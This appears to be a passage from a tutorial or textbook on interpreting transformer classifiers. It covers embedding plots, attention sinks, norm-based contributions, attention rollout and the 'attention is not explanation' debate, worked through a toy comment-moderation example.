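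Experts disagree about whether t-SNE plots are suitable for finding outliers. Jeon and colleagues recommend both t-SNE and UMAP for this task, partly because participants in an earlier user study found outliers best with those plots. Bergam and colleagues consider t-SNE unsuitable. They proved that it cannot draw any point extremely far from the rest, and in a sample of 5,050 financial transactions it mixed the 50 frauds in with the ordinary transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. The two groups seem to mean different things by "outlier". A comment that fits poorly into its cluster may stand out in a t-SNE plot, but one unlike anything else in the dataset may end up inside a cluster.

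### AttentionViz

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) projects the queries and keys of one attention head, taken from many sentences, into a single plot, so that tokens with high attention weights between them should be close. The paper used 200 sentences per dataset, which gave about 10,000 dots for each head.

Attention depends on dot products, but a plot shows distances. In head A, the small head worked out earlier, the [CLS] query is (1, 2), the key for "not" is (0, 1) and the key for "idiot" is (2, 1). Both keys are 1.41 away from the query, yet "not" gets an attention weight of 0.18 and "idiot" gets 0.73.

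Yeh and colleagues reduce this problem by adding the same vector to every key, so that the keys and queries have the same average. This changes all of a query's dot products by the same amount, so the attention weights after the softmax stay the same. In head A, this vector is (−⅓, ⅓). The distance from the [CLS] query to "idiot" becomes 0.94 and the distance to "not" becomes 1.49, so the closer key now has the heavier weight. They also multiply all queries by a number and divide all keys by it, which makes the two sets similar in size without changing the dot products.

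After these steps, distance was a good guide to attention. The average rank correlation between distances and dot products was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that a larger dot product always went with a smaller distance. These distances were measured between the full vectors, so projecting them to two dimensions can still weaken this relationship.

AttentionViz shows all 144 heads of BERT-base as small plots. Some of the plots formed spirals, which came from heads that attend to the next token. One machine-learning researcher who tried the tool liked the spirals but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The tool leaves out the value vectors, so even a perfect plot would show where a head attends but not what it adds to the result.

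### A plot that mixes classes the model separates

A PCA plot can hide the information a classifier relies on. Suppose eight comments are each represented by a vector with three entries. The first entry is 10 for comments about politics and −10 for comments about sport, the second is 5 for long comments and −5 for short ones, and the third is 0.25 for abusive comments and −0.25 for harmless ones. Each comment has a different combination of these values.

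Suppose the last layer uses only the third entry, multiplying it by 6 to get the raw number for "abusive" minus the raw number for "not abusive". The difference is 1.5 for every abusive comment and −1.5 for every harmless one. These give scores of 0.82 and 0.18, so the classifier labels all eight comments correctly.

The variances of the three entries are 100, 25 and 0.0625, so PCA keeps the first two. The eight comments land on four spots, each shared by one abusive and one harmless comment. An engineer would conclude that the model cannot tell abusive comments from harmless ones. The software would report that the plot captures 99.95% of the variance, which sounds reassuring but has nothing to do with the label. This is less likely in the last layer of a fine-tuned model than in earlier layers, because training tends to push the labels apart in the last layer.

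Cashman and colleagues suggest testing whether classes are separable by training a classifier on the full vectors instead of looking at a plot. In the example, a classifier trained this way would perfectly separate abusive from harmless comments. Another would perfectly separate politics from sport, although the moderation classifier does not use the topic.

Separability shows that the vectors contain information, but only an intervention can show that the classifier uses it. Setting the first entry of each vector to zero changes no scores, while setting the third to zero moves every score to 0.5.

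### A plot that restates the prediction

In the opposite case, the plot looks like a good explanation. The engineers project the final [CLS] embeddings, colour the dots by predicted label and get two neat clusters. "You are not an idiot" is in the abusive cluster, close to "You are an idiot".

The last step is a single linear layer with two labels, so a flat boundary separates the vectors that get one label from those that get the other. Training has moved the vectors to fit this boundary, so any classifier that is confident about most comments should produce clusters that match its predictions. The dot's position among the abusive comments therefore adds little to the score of 0.82.

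A plot of token embeddings does not show why a comment received its score. With "You are an idiot", the classifier might react to the word "idiot" wherever it appears, to any sentence that starts with "You are", or to the combination. All three would put the comment in the same cluster. If someone shuffled the training labels and the model memorised them, the training comments would still form neat clusters, with no sensible reason behind them.

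Plotting earlier layers can show roughly where in the model the clusters appear, but not which words caused them. The engineers can learn more by colouring the dots by the moderators' labels, because dots of the wrong colour are then mistakes. The plot still doesn't show what caused each mistake.

### Does the dot still stand for the word?

In a plot of tokens, each dot is labeled with a word. Two results from Brunner and colleagues, given earlier, seem to conflict on whether that label is still right in BERT's last layer. They could recover 93% of the tokens there, but the original token's median contribution was only 10.7%.

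To recover a token, the program applied a learned linear map to its final embedding and picked the closest input embedding from the same text. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so the program chose among a few dozen candidates rather than BERT's whole vocabulary. The contribution figure instead measures how sensitive the final embedding is to the original token, as a share of its sensitivity to all tokens.

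A small share can be enough to identify a word. If one token out of 58 contributes 10.7%, the other 57 average 1.6% each. A linear map can also pick out the directions that preserve a word's identity and discard the rest of the vector. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions, yet recovery from the last layer failed for only about 7% of tokens, so a word could often be identified even where another contributed more.

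However, a plot doesn't apply the learned map. Brunner and colleagues found that without the map, BERT's vectors stayed close to their own input embeddings only up to about layer 4, and the match got steadily worse after that. A late-layer dot labeled "idiot" therefore did come from that word, but its position may depend more on the rest of the comment.

Mixing also makes these vectors useful. According to Yeh and colleagues, an earlier team plotted BERT's embeddings of one word in many sentences and found clusters that matched the word's different senses. The dots for "idiot" used as an insult should therefore be separate from those for "idiot" in the title of a novel.

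### Two traps in the vectors themselves

Some errors occur even without projection. Similarity searches such as exBERT's use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. One large entry can dominate the result. The vectors (20, 1, 1) and (20, −1, −1) have a dot product of 398 and each has a squared length of 402, so their similarity is 0.99. Without the first entry, it would be −1.

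If a few entries are large in nearly every embedding vector, nearly all the vectors look similar, and the other entries barely affect which ones are listed as nearest neighbours. A simple check is to subtract each entry's average over the dataset, divide by its standard deviation and repeat the search. If the neighbours change a lot, the first list mostly reflected those few large entries.

Directions in an embedding space can also seem to have a simpler meaning than they do. A common way to interpret one entry of a vector, often called a neuron, is to collect the sentences in which its value is highest and look for a theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that this method produced convincing themes for neurons in BERT's last layer. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the same model with a different dataset, they found that what had looked like one simple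 concept was something more complex.

A dataset covers only part of the space of possible vectors, so a direction can track one concept in that dataset and something else elsewhere. Suppose the news site's comments that score highest along a direction are insults. If most comments there that address someone as "you" are insults, the direction might track direct address instead, and the top sentences on a cookery forum would be friendly advice. The paper therefore distinguishes directions that hold for one dataset from global ones that hold everywhere. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey that covers this work, BERT has some meaningful global directions. An engineer who finds an "insult direction" should test it on text from other sources before calling it that.

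### What the plots are good for

Embedding plots are useful when they lead to something that people can check without the plot. Jeon and colleagues note that analysts use them to check labels by looking for points that do not fit their class. The news site's engineers could colour 2,000 training comments by the moderators' labels and read the comments labelled harmless that appear in the middle of the abusive cluster. Some will be labelling mistakes and others will be difficult comments with correct labels. Each takes a few seconds to read, so false alarms waste little time. The plot will miss some mistakes, particularly if the model has already memorised the wrong labels.

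Duplicates are even easier to confirm. Two copies of a comment get the same vector, and slightly edited copies usually get similar ones. Tight clusters of dots can reveal spam campaigns, or comments that appear in both the training and test data and make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The engineers should confirm these duplicates by measuring distances between the full vectors, since unrelated comments may also appear at the same spot in the plot.

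Colouring the dots by whether the prediction was right can reveal groups of similar mistakes. If "You are not an idiot" has a dozen misclassified neighbours and most of them contain a negated insult, the engineers have found a weakness to investigate. They can then write 200 new comments with negated insults and count how many the classifier removes.

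## Attention weight and the contribution of a token

Attention maps show weights but not the size of the value vectors that the weights multiply, so a token with a small weight can contribute more than a token with a large one. Researchers have developed several corrections for this, and some give very different results from the original maps.

### Weight times length

A head updates token *i* by adding up the value vectors v(xⱼ) of all tokens, each multiplied by its weight αᵢⱼ. The layer then multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and the part of that matrix that applies to this head is Wᴼ:

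yᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)) Wᴼ

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part separately and then adding, so the output is also

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) = v(xⱼ)Wᴼ

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of αᵢⱼf(xⱼ), which is the weight times the length of f(xⱼ). The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 adds 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 adds 0.4. The second token contributes five times as much, although an attention map would show it at a quarter of the intensity.

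Head A shows a milder version of this. Its value vectors have length 3.16 for "not" and 2.24 for "idiot", and we assume its output matrix leaves them unchanged. In the [CLS] row, "idiot" has about four times the weight of "not", but its contribution is only 2.9 times as large (1.63 against 0.57). In the row that updates "idiot", both words have a weight of 0.40 and would look identical on an attention map, but "not" contributes 1.26 and "idiot" 0.89.

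Kobayashi and colleagues tested how much this matters by running BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, vector lengths typically stayed within 22% of the average, so for most words the attention weight is a fair guide to the word's contribution. But in the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The discrepancy was largest for the separator token. Clark and colleagues had suspected that heads put their weight on it as a "no-op" when they would otherwise add nothing useful. The vector lengths support this. The separator drew large weights but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

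Common words also contribute less in BERT because their vectors are shorter. The rarer a word was in the training data, the longer its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), while its attention weight hardly depended on frequency (0.06). "Not" is far more common than "idiot", so an attention map from BERT probably overstates the contribution of "not" relative to that of "idiot". Fine-tuning a moderation classifier could change this.

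Translation lets researchers check attention weights and contributions against known right answers, which are rarely available for explanations of a label. People had marked which German word corresponds to each English word in a set of sentences. Kobayashi and colleagues tried to recover these pairs from a translation model by linking each word to the one with either the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Two older programs built for the task had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

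### Attention sinks

Recent generative models concentrate their attention even more than BERT, usually on the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the largest, with 405 billion parameters, 78% of the heads gave the first token at least 80% of their weight on average, compared with 46% of the heads in the version with 8 billion parameters.

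One head in Google's Gemma 7B shows how a sink can be useful. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head makes a large update when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none when it isn't. Softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when there is no apostrophe, and it has little effect on a token with a short value vector.

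Two other experiments fit this account. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) gave models an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero, and the sink moved from the first token to that key. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the sink disappeared when the attention step was followed by a gate that can scale a head's output down to almost nothing. Whether a map shows a sink therefore depends partly on the model's design.

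Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they limit how much tokens mix. They changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further into the other tokens' embeddings when they had removed the first token.

But a sink can also affect the model's embeddings. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others had value vectors of ordinary length and added much the same vector to every part of the image, which the paper calls broadcasting. Both kinds appear as the same dark stripe on an attention map. Setting the value vector to zero made little difference for the first kind, but removing a broadcasting sink's contribution changed the model's final embeddings.

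Language models show signs of the same split. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a detector to spot false answers from how strongly tokens act as sinks. The detector relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, but the researchers did not test whether these sinks cause the errors. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models. In the deeper layers, removing heads with stronger sinks on the first token tended to lower the models' scores on a general knowledge test less.

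Hiding a sink can make an attention map misleading. Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.90, "idiot" 0.06 and "not" 0.04. If a designer hides the separator and rescales the rest, "idiot" gets 0.60 and "not" gets 0.40, so the head appears to be weighted clearly toward "idiot". If the separator's vector is short, the head contributed very little, and the rescaled map exaggerates that contribution.

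### How much comes from other tokens

So far, the correction covers only the attention heads. The residual connection then adds the token's old vector back in, and layer normalisation rescales the result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the calculation to this whole attention block. They split its output into a vector that comes from the other tokens and one that comes from the token itself, through either attention or the residual connection. The context-mixing ratio is

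r = ‖from other tokens‖ / (‖from other tokens‖ + ‖from the token itself‖)

where ‖·‖ means the length of a vector. The split is exact, because layer normalisation divides every part of the sum by the same number.

Head A shows the effect of the residual connection. When the head updates [CLS], 91% of the attention weight is on other tokens. They contribute 0.18 × (−3, 1) + 0.73 × (2, 1) = (0.92, 0.91), which has length 1.29. If the old [CLS] vector is (4, 3), the part from [CLS] itself, including the residual connection, is (4.09, 3), which has length 5.07. The other tokens then account for 1.29/6.36, or 20%, of the sum of the two lengths.

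The averages for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a retrained version of BERT, show a similar drop:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, lengths and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Weights, lengths, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

A block thus mostly keeps what was already in a token's embedding, although an attention map gives the impression that it replaces nearly everything. This may explain why other researchers could remove many attention heads, or make their weights uniform, with almost no loss of accuracy. Keeping most of the embedding also suits BERT's original training, in which most tokens are visible and the model only has to reproduce them. For hidden words, which the model has to infer from context, the ratio in the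 middle and later layers was 19–30%, compared with 15–20% overall.

The 18.8% measures something different from the estimate by Brunner and colleagues that a token's own input accounts for only 30.6% of its embedding after one layer, though the two figures seem to clash. Brunner and colleagues used gradients, which ignore the size of the input vectors, and measured the effect of every other token separately before adding them up. The context-mixing ratio first combines the other tokens into one vector, in which opposing effects can cancel. It also leaves out the feed-forward layer.

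Attention can be important to a classifier even when the ratio is low. The [CLS] token's input is the same for every comment, so all the information that distinguishes "You are not an idiot" from a recipe has to come through the small part that attention contributes.

### Different weights with the same output

Suppose a head combines three tokens whose value vectors have only one entry each: 1, 2 and 3. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the output is 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it is 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.3, which is also 2. The middle token would look minor in a map of the first set of weights and dominant in a map of the second, even though the rest of the model receives the same number.

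Brunner and colleagues proved that this is possible in real models whenever a text has sufficiently more tokens than each value vector has entries. The vectors f(xⱼ) for a text of *n* tokens form the rows of a matrix T. In BERT-base, each value vector has 64 entries, so at most 64 rows of T can be linearly independent. If *n* is larger than 64, some combinations of rows add up to zero. Adding the coefficients of such a combination to the attention weights changes the weights but not the output. In the example above, the coefficients are (−0.3, 0.6, −0.3).

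The new weights must also be a possible softmax output, so they have to be positive and add up to 1. Fixing the sum uses up one more degree of freedom, so the proof guarantees alternatives for texts of 66 or more tokens. The original weights are all positive, because a softmax never gives exactly zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive. The seven-token comment is far shorter than 66 tokens, and unless its vectors happen to be dependent, only one set of weights gives each head's output.

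For longer texts, Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting the weights into a part that has no effect on the output and a part at right angles to it, which they called effective attention:

A = A∥ + A⊥, with A∥T = 0, so AT = A⊥T

In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, roughly (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers still give an output of 2, but they add up to 0.86 instead of 1. Effective attention can also be negative, which makes it awkward to draw as shading. When the researchers applied it to BERT, the peak on the separator in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the vector lengths. However, multiplying weight by length corrects for tiny vectors in texts of any size, while effective attention is normally identical to ordinary attention in texts of up to 64 tokens, even if some tokens have tiny vectors.

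The proof treats the weights as if they could vary freely, but a head has to compute them from queries and keys. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out that short queries and keys restrict which tables of weights a head can produce, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternatives in the proof. They concluded that the weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, though still not unique. They also designed encoders with longer value vectors, which raise the limit on text length, and found no loss of accuracy across ten classification datasets.

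A more basic reply is that the model did compute one particular set of weights. The queries and keys determine these weights completely for a given model and text, so a map that shows them is correct. The weights also affect what would happen if a token changed. If the value 3 in the example became 5 and the weights stayed the same, the first set would give 2.8 and the second 2.2. This seems a good defence of the map as a record of the computation, but a weaker defence of reading importance from it, since two maps that give the middle token different weights can lead to the same label. The next section covers the wider dispute over whether trained classifiers really have alternative weights that would mislead a reader.

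### Following attention through the layers

Each of these corrections applies to a single layer, but a classifier has many. In a late layer, the vector at "idiot" already contains information from "not", so attention to "idiot" is partly attention to "not". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention back to the original words.

Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix W. It then allows for the residual connection by giving half the weight to each token's own position, where I is the matrix that leaves every token as it is:

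Â = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout. Each entry is the sum of the values of all paths from an input token to a final embedding, where the value of a path is the product of its weights.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens. Suppose the averaged weights in the first layer are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for updating [CLS], (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for "not" and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for "idiot", always in the order [CLS], "not", "idiot". Mixing in the residual connection gives:

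| Token to update | [CLS] | not | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| idiot | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the second layer, only the [CLS] row matters. If its weights are also (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), it too becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The rollout for "not" is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.37 for "idiot" and 0.40 for [CLS]. A map of the last layer alone would make "idiot" three times as important as "not", while rollout makes it 1.6 times as important. The largest part of the score for "not", 0.09, comes through "idiot".

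Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from a final embedding to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "not", the three paths carry 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, a total of 0.5. For "idiot", the total is 0.7. The method handles each input token separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. It is also much slower, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

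Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for ordinary attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment classifier built from DistilBERT, they compared all three with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in that order. They warned that rollout and flow rest on many simplifying assumptions.

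One of these assumptions is that attention and the residual connection contribute equally to a block's output. This implies that 48.6% of the output comes from other tokens on average in BERT-base, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measured 18.8%. The error compounds over 12 layers. The direct path through a token's own position retains 0.02% of the original vector if the token keeps half of its vector at each layer, but 7% if it keeps 80%.

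The split also changes the words' relative importance. With 20% for attention and 80% for the residual connection, the two-layer example gives 0.08 for "not" and 0.20 for "idiot". "Idiot" is now 2.4 times as important as "not", although none of the attention weights have changed.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, tested these corrections on BERT classifiers for film reviews, pairs of sentences and hate speech. They ran rollout on several versions of each layer's matrix and compared the scores for the words with scores based on gradients. The rank correlations were:

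| What rollout combines | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, equal split | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured split | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Contributions, equal split | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Contributions, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the attention block's normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both of the layer's normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

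Standard rollout, in the top row, did no better than chance on two tasks and barely better on hate speech. Using contributions and the measured residual fixed most of this. Results were poor in the fifth row, which includes only the first of a layer's two normalisations and uses the same calculation that produced the figure of 18.8%. Modarressi and colleagues found that the most extreme learned weights in the two normalisations work in opposite directions. They suspect that the effects partly cancel out, which would explain why this partial correction does so badly. The 18.8% may therefore describe the attention block better than the whole layer. Without normalisation the figure is 22.3%, which is still far from an equal split.

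These correlations compare one estimate with another. Gradients have their own weaknesses, so a high correlation with them is weaker evidence than removing words and recording the new score. The best version in the table also ignores most of what the feed-forward layers do.

### Movement without direction

Later work describes rollout more modestly. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" and "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, and does not claim that the matrices trace how the embeddings change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to images of manufactured parts, notes that rollout's estimate of what reaches the [CLS] token does not depend on which label scores highest.

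Contributions have the same limitation, because a length has no direction. Suppose the output of head A went straight to the final linear layer, and the first entry of the output were the raw number for "abusive" minus the raw number for "not abusive". In that entry, "idiot" adds 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 and "not" adds 0.18 × −3 = −0.54. "Idiot" therefore moves the comment towards removal, and "not" cancels more than a third of that effect. A map of contributions would shade both words in the same colour, with 1.63 for "idiot" and 0.57 for "not". A moderator could easily take the lighter shade on "not" to mean that it also counted slightly against the comment.

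If an engineer swapped the two labels in the final linear layer, the "abusive" score for "You are not an idiot" would fall from 0.82 to 0.18, and the site would leave the comment up. Every attention weight, contribution and rollout score would stay the same.

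## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Attention weights alone can't determine a label, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether they explain predictions in some weaker sense. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that they largely do not. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments had not shown this. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) calls the matter "an active research question".

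The argument against attention runs roughly as follows:

1. A faithful explanation should agree with other measures of how much each word matters to the prediction.
2. If the weights explain the prediction, very different weights should give a different prediction.
3. In trained text classifiers, attention weights usually meet neither condition.
4. So attention weights are not faithful explanations of what these classifiers predict.

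Much of the later dispute was about whether a faithful explanation has to meet the two conditions. Experiments can show whether classifiers meet them, but not that a faithful explanation must.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, updating a vector at each word. Their networks read each text in both directions, so each word's vector could contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer gave each word one weight and added up the weighted vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into a score. This design has one set of weights per text, so nobody has to choose a layer, head or row before drawing the map.

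They trained such networks on seven classification datasets, ranging from film reviews to hospital discharge notes, and on several tasks involving questions or pairs of sentences. For each word, they then computed two other scores. One was a gradient, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the change in the prediction when they left the word out, a method the next section examines.

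They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table below shows some of the averages, with separate values for the two labels where their results differed.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients | Attention and leaving words out | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
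|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Hospital notes (diabetes or not) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half for random rankings. For the hockey and baseball posts, they agree on about 55% of pairs. Rankings from gradients and from leaving words out usually agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

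The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately, so the vector at "idiot" contains only that word. Agreement is much higher there. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement is lower for recurrent networks because the vector at each word also contains other words, yet the map shows the weight on that vector as if it belonged to one word.

Some of the improvement follows from how the gradient is calculated, though. With the attention weights held fixed, a word's gradient in the simple network equals its attention weight times another factor, so the weight helps to determine both rankings. Leaving words out is a better check because it has no such formula, and that agreement was also about 0.375 higher on average for the simple network.

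Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or the effect of leaving words out as the truth about a model. They also admitted that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is close to arbitrary, which lowers the rank correlation τ. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and the effect of leaving words out.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

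Jain and Wallace tested the second condition by changing a trained network's attention weights and nothing else. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. For many texts this change was small, even when one word had originally held most of the weight.

They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights on entirely separate words. The [CLS] rows of heads A and B from earlier, one favouring "idiot" and the other "not", have a divergence of 0.19. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

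One of their examples is a hostile film review that the network scored 0.01 for "positive". The original attention map highlighted "waste", while the adversarial map highlighted "was" and left the score at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. A reader who saw only the adversarial map would have attributed the result to "was".

Arithmetic shows how this can happen. If the last step is linear, each word's vector has a fixed push towards or away from a label, and the raw number behind the score is the average of these pushes, weighted by attention. Suppose a recurrent network has mixed the words of "You are not an idiot" so thoroughly that all five pushes are between 1.4 and 1.6. Any attention weights will then give a score between 0.80 and 0.83. If instead the push is 4 at "idiot", −3 at "not" and 0 elsewhere, the score could be anything from 0.05 to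 0.98, depending on the weights.

Jain and Wallace found that changing the attention weights changed some predictions but not others. Predictions did change when the network had recognised diabetes in a patient's notes, probably because a few words reliably indicate the disease. They considered the diabetes result an exception.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked whether the weights show which of the attention layer's inputs (the mixed vectors, not the original words) matter to the label. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the final layer. Their classifiers sorted reviews and Yahoo Answers questions into five or ten categories. Some attended to words and then to whole sentences, and others only to words.

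In the networks that attended to sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label.

Serrano and Smith then removed inputs in order of attention weight, highest first, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared this order with one based on gradients, which ignores how large the weights are. In all 16 models whose encoders mixed neighbouring or distant words, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In ten of the 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the texts.

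Even the better order often required removing a large share of the inputs, and some of these networks attended to hundreds of words at once. A list of that many words would be of little use as an explanation, even if it were accurate.

When Serrano and Smith took out the encoder, so that the weights applied to unmixed word vectors, the label changed after far fewer removals. The attention order then did about as well as the gradient order, or better. Along with the results for the averaging network, this is good evidence that mixing causes much of the problem. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues' (2022) review of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, describes a remedy that also supports this. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to keep the vectors at different words distinct, and found that the attention weights became more faithful.

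Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important its inputs are. This is milder than Jain and Wallace's title and seems to describe both sets of results fairly.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the evidence of weak correlation convincing and did not dispute it. Their objections were to the experiments with changed weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued, first, that attention weights depend on the rest of the network, because the parameters that compute them are trained together with all the others. Jain and Wallace broke this connection by choosing new weights for each text separately. They showed that other weights could give nearly the same predictions, but not that any trained model would produce those weights.

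Their other objection was that the weights can be "an explanation" without being "the explanation". An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so the final layer combines 179 vectors into a single score. Unsurprisingly, many combinations give the same result, but the network actually computed one of them.

The point about trained models is strong, and it called for a new experiment. The point about several explanations is weaker for someone who has to act on the map. If a commenter learns that the classifier removed "You are not an idiot" with most of its attention on "idiot", but would have given the same score with most of it on "are", neither map shows which word to change. Jain and Wallace had anticipated the objection about several explanations, and thought that a model should highlight all the plausible ones.

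Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own tests on six of the classification datasets, and the table gives results for four. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and attention weights | Film reviews (IMDb) | Film sentences (SST) | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.902 | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.938 |
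| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.879 | 0.822 | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple, weights from an adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The top two rows show whether the recurrent network needed learned attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered F1 on film reviews only from 0.902 to 0.879. The loss was less than 0.01 on the two news datasets, which the table leaves out. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One was the hockey and baseball set, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations.

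This is a good reason not to generalize from the news datasets, but it doesn't help someone looking at an attention map. A classifier that hardly relies on its attention weights still produces weights that add up to 1, and the map doesn't show how little they matter to the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary when no one deliberately changes them. The weights were fairly stable for film sentences but varied a good deal between training runs for patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients were therefore less remarkable than they seemed.

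The lower four rows come from a simple model that processes each word without its context. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave it fixed attention weights from elsewhere and measured how well it learned the task. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights, better than with equal weights or its own learned weights. So the recurrent network had put its weight on words that are informative even out of context, which would be hard to explain if the weights were arbitrary.

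For the last row, they trained an adversary, a complete recurrent network that imitates the original's predictions while using different attention weights. Training minimised

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original. TVD is the distance between their predictions ŷ, KL measures how far apart their attention weights α are, and λ sets how much the difference in weights counts. This removes the flaw in the earlier experiment, because one set of parameters has to produce the new weights for every text.

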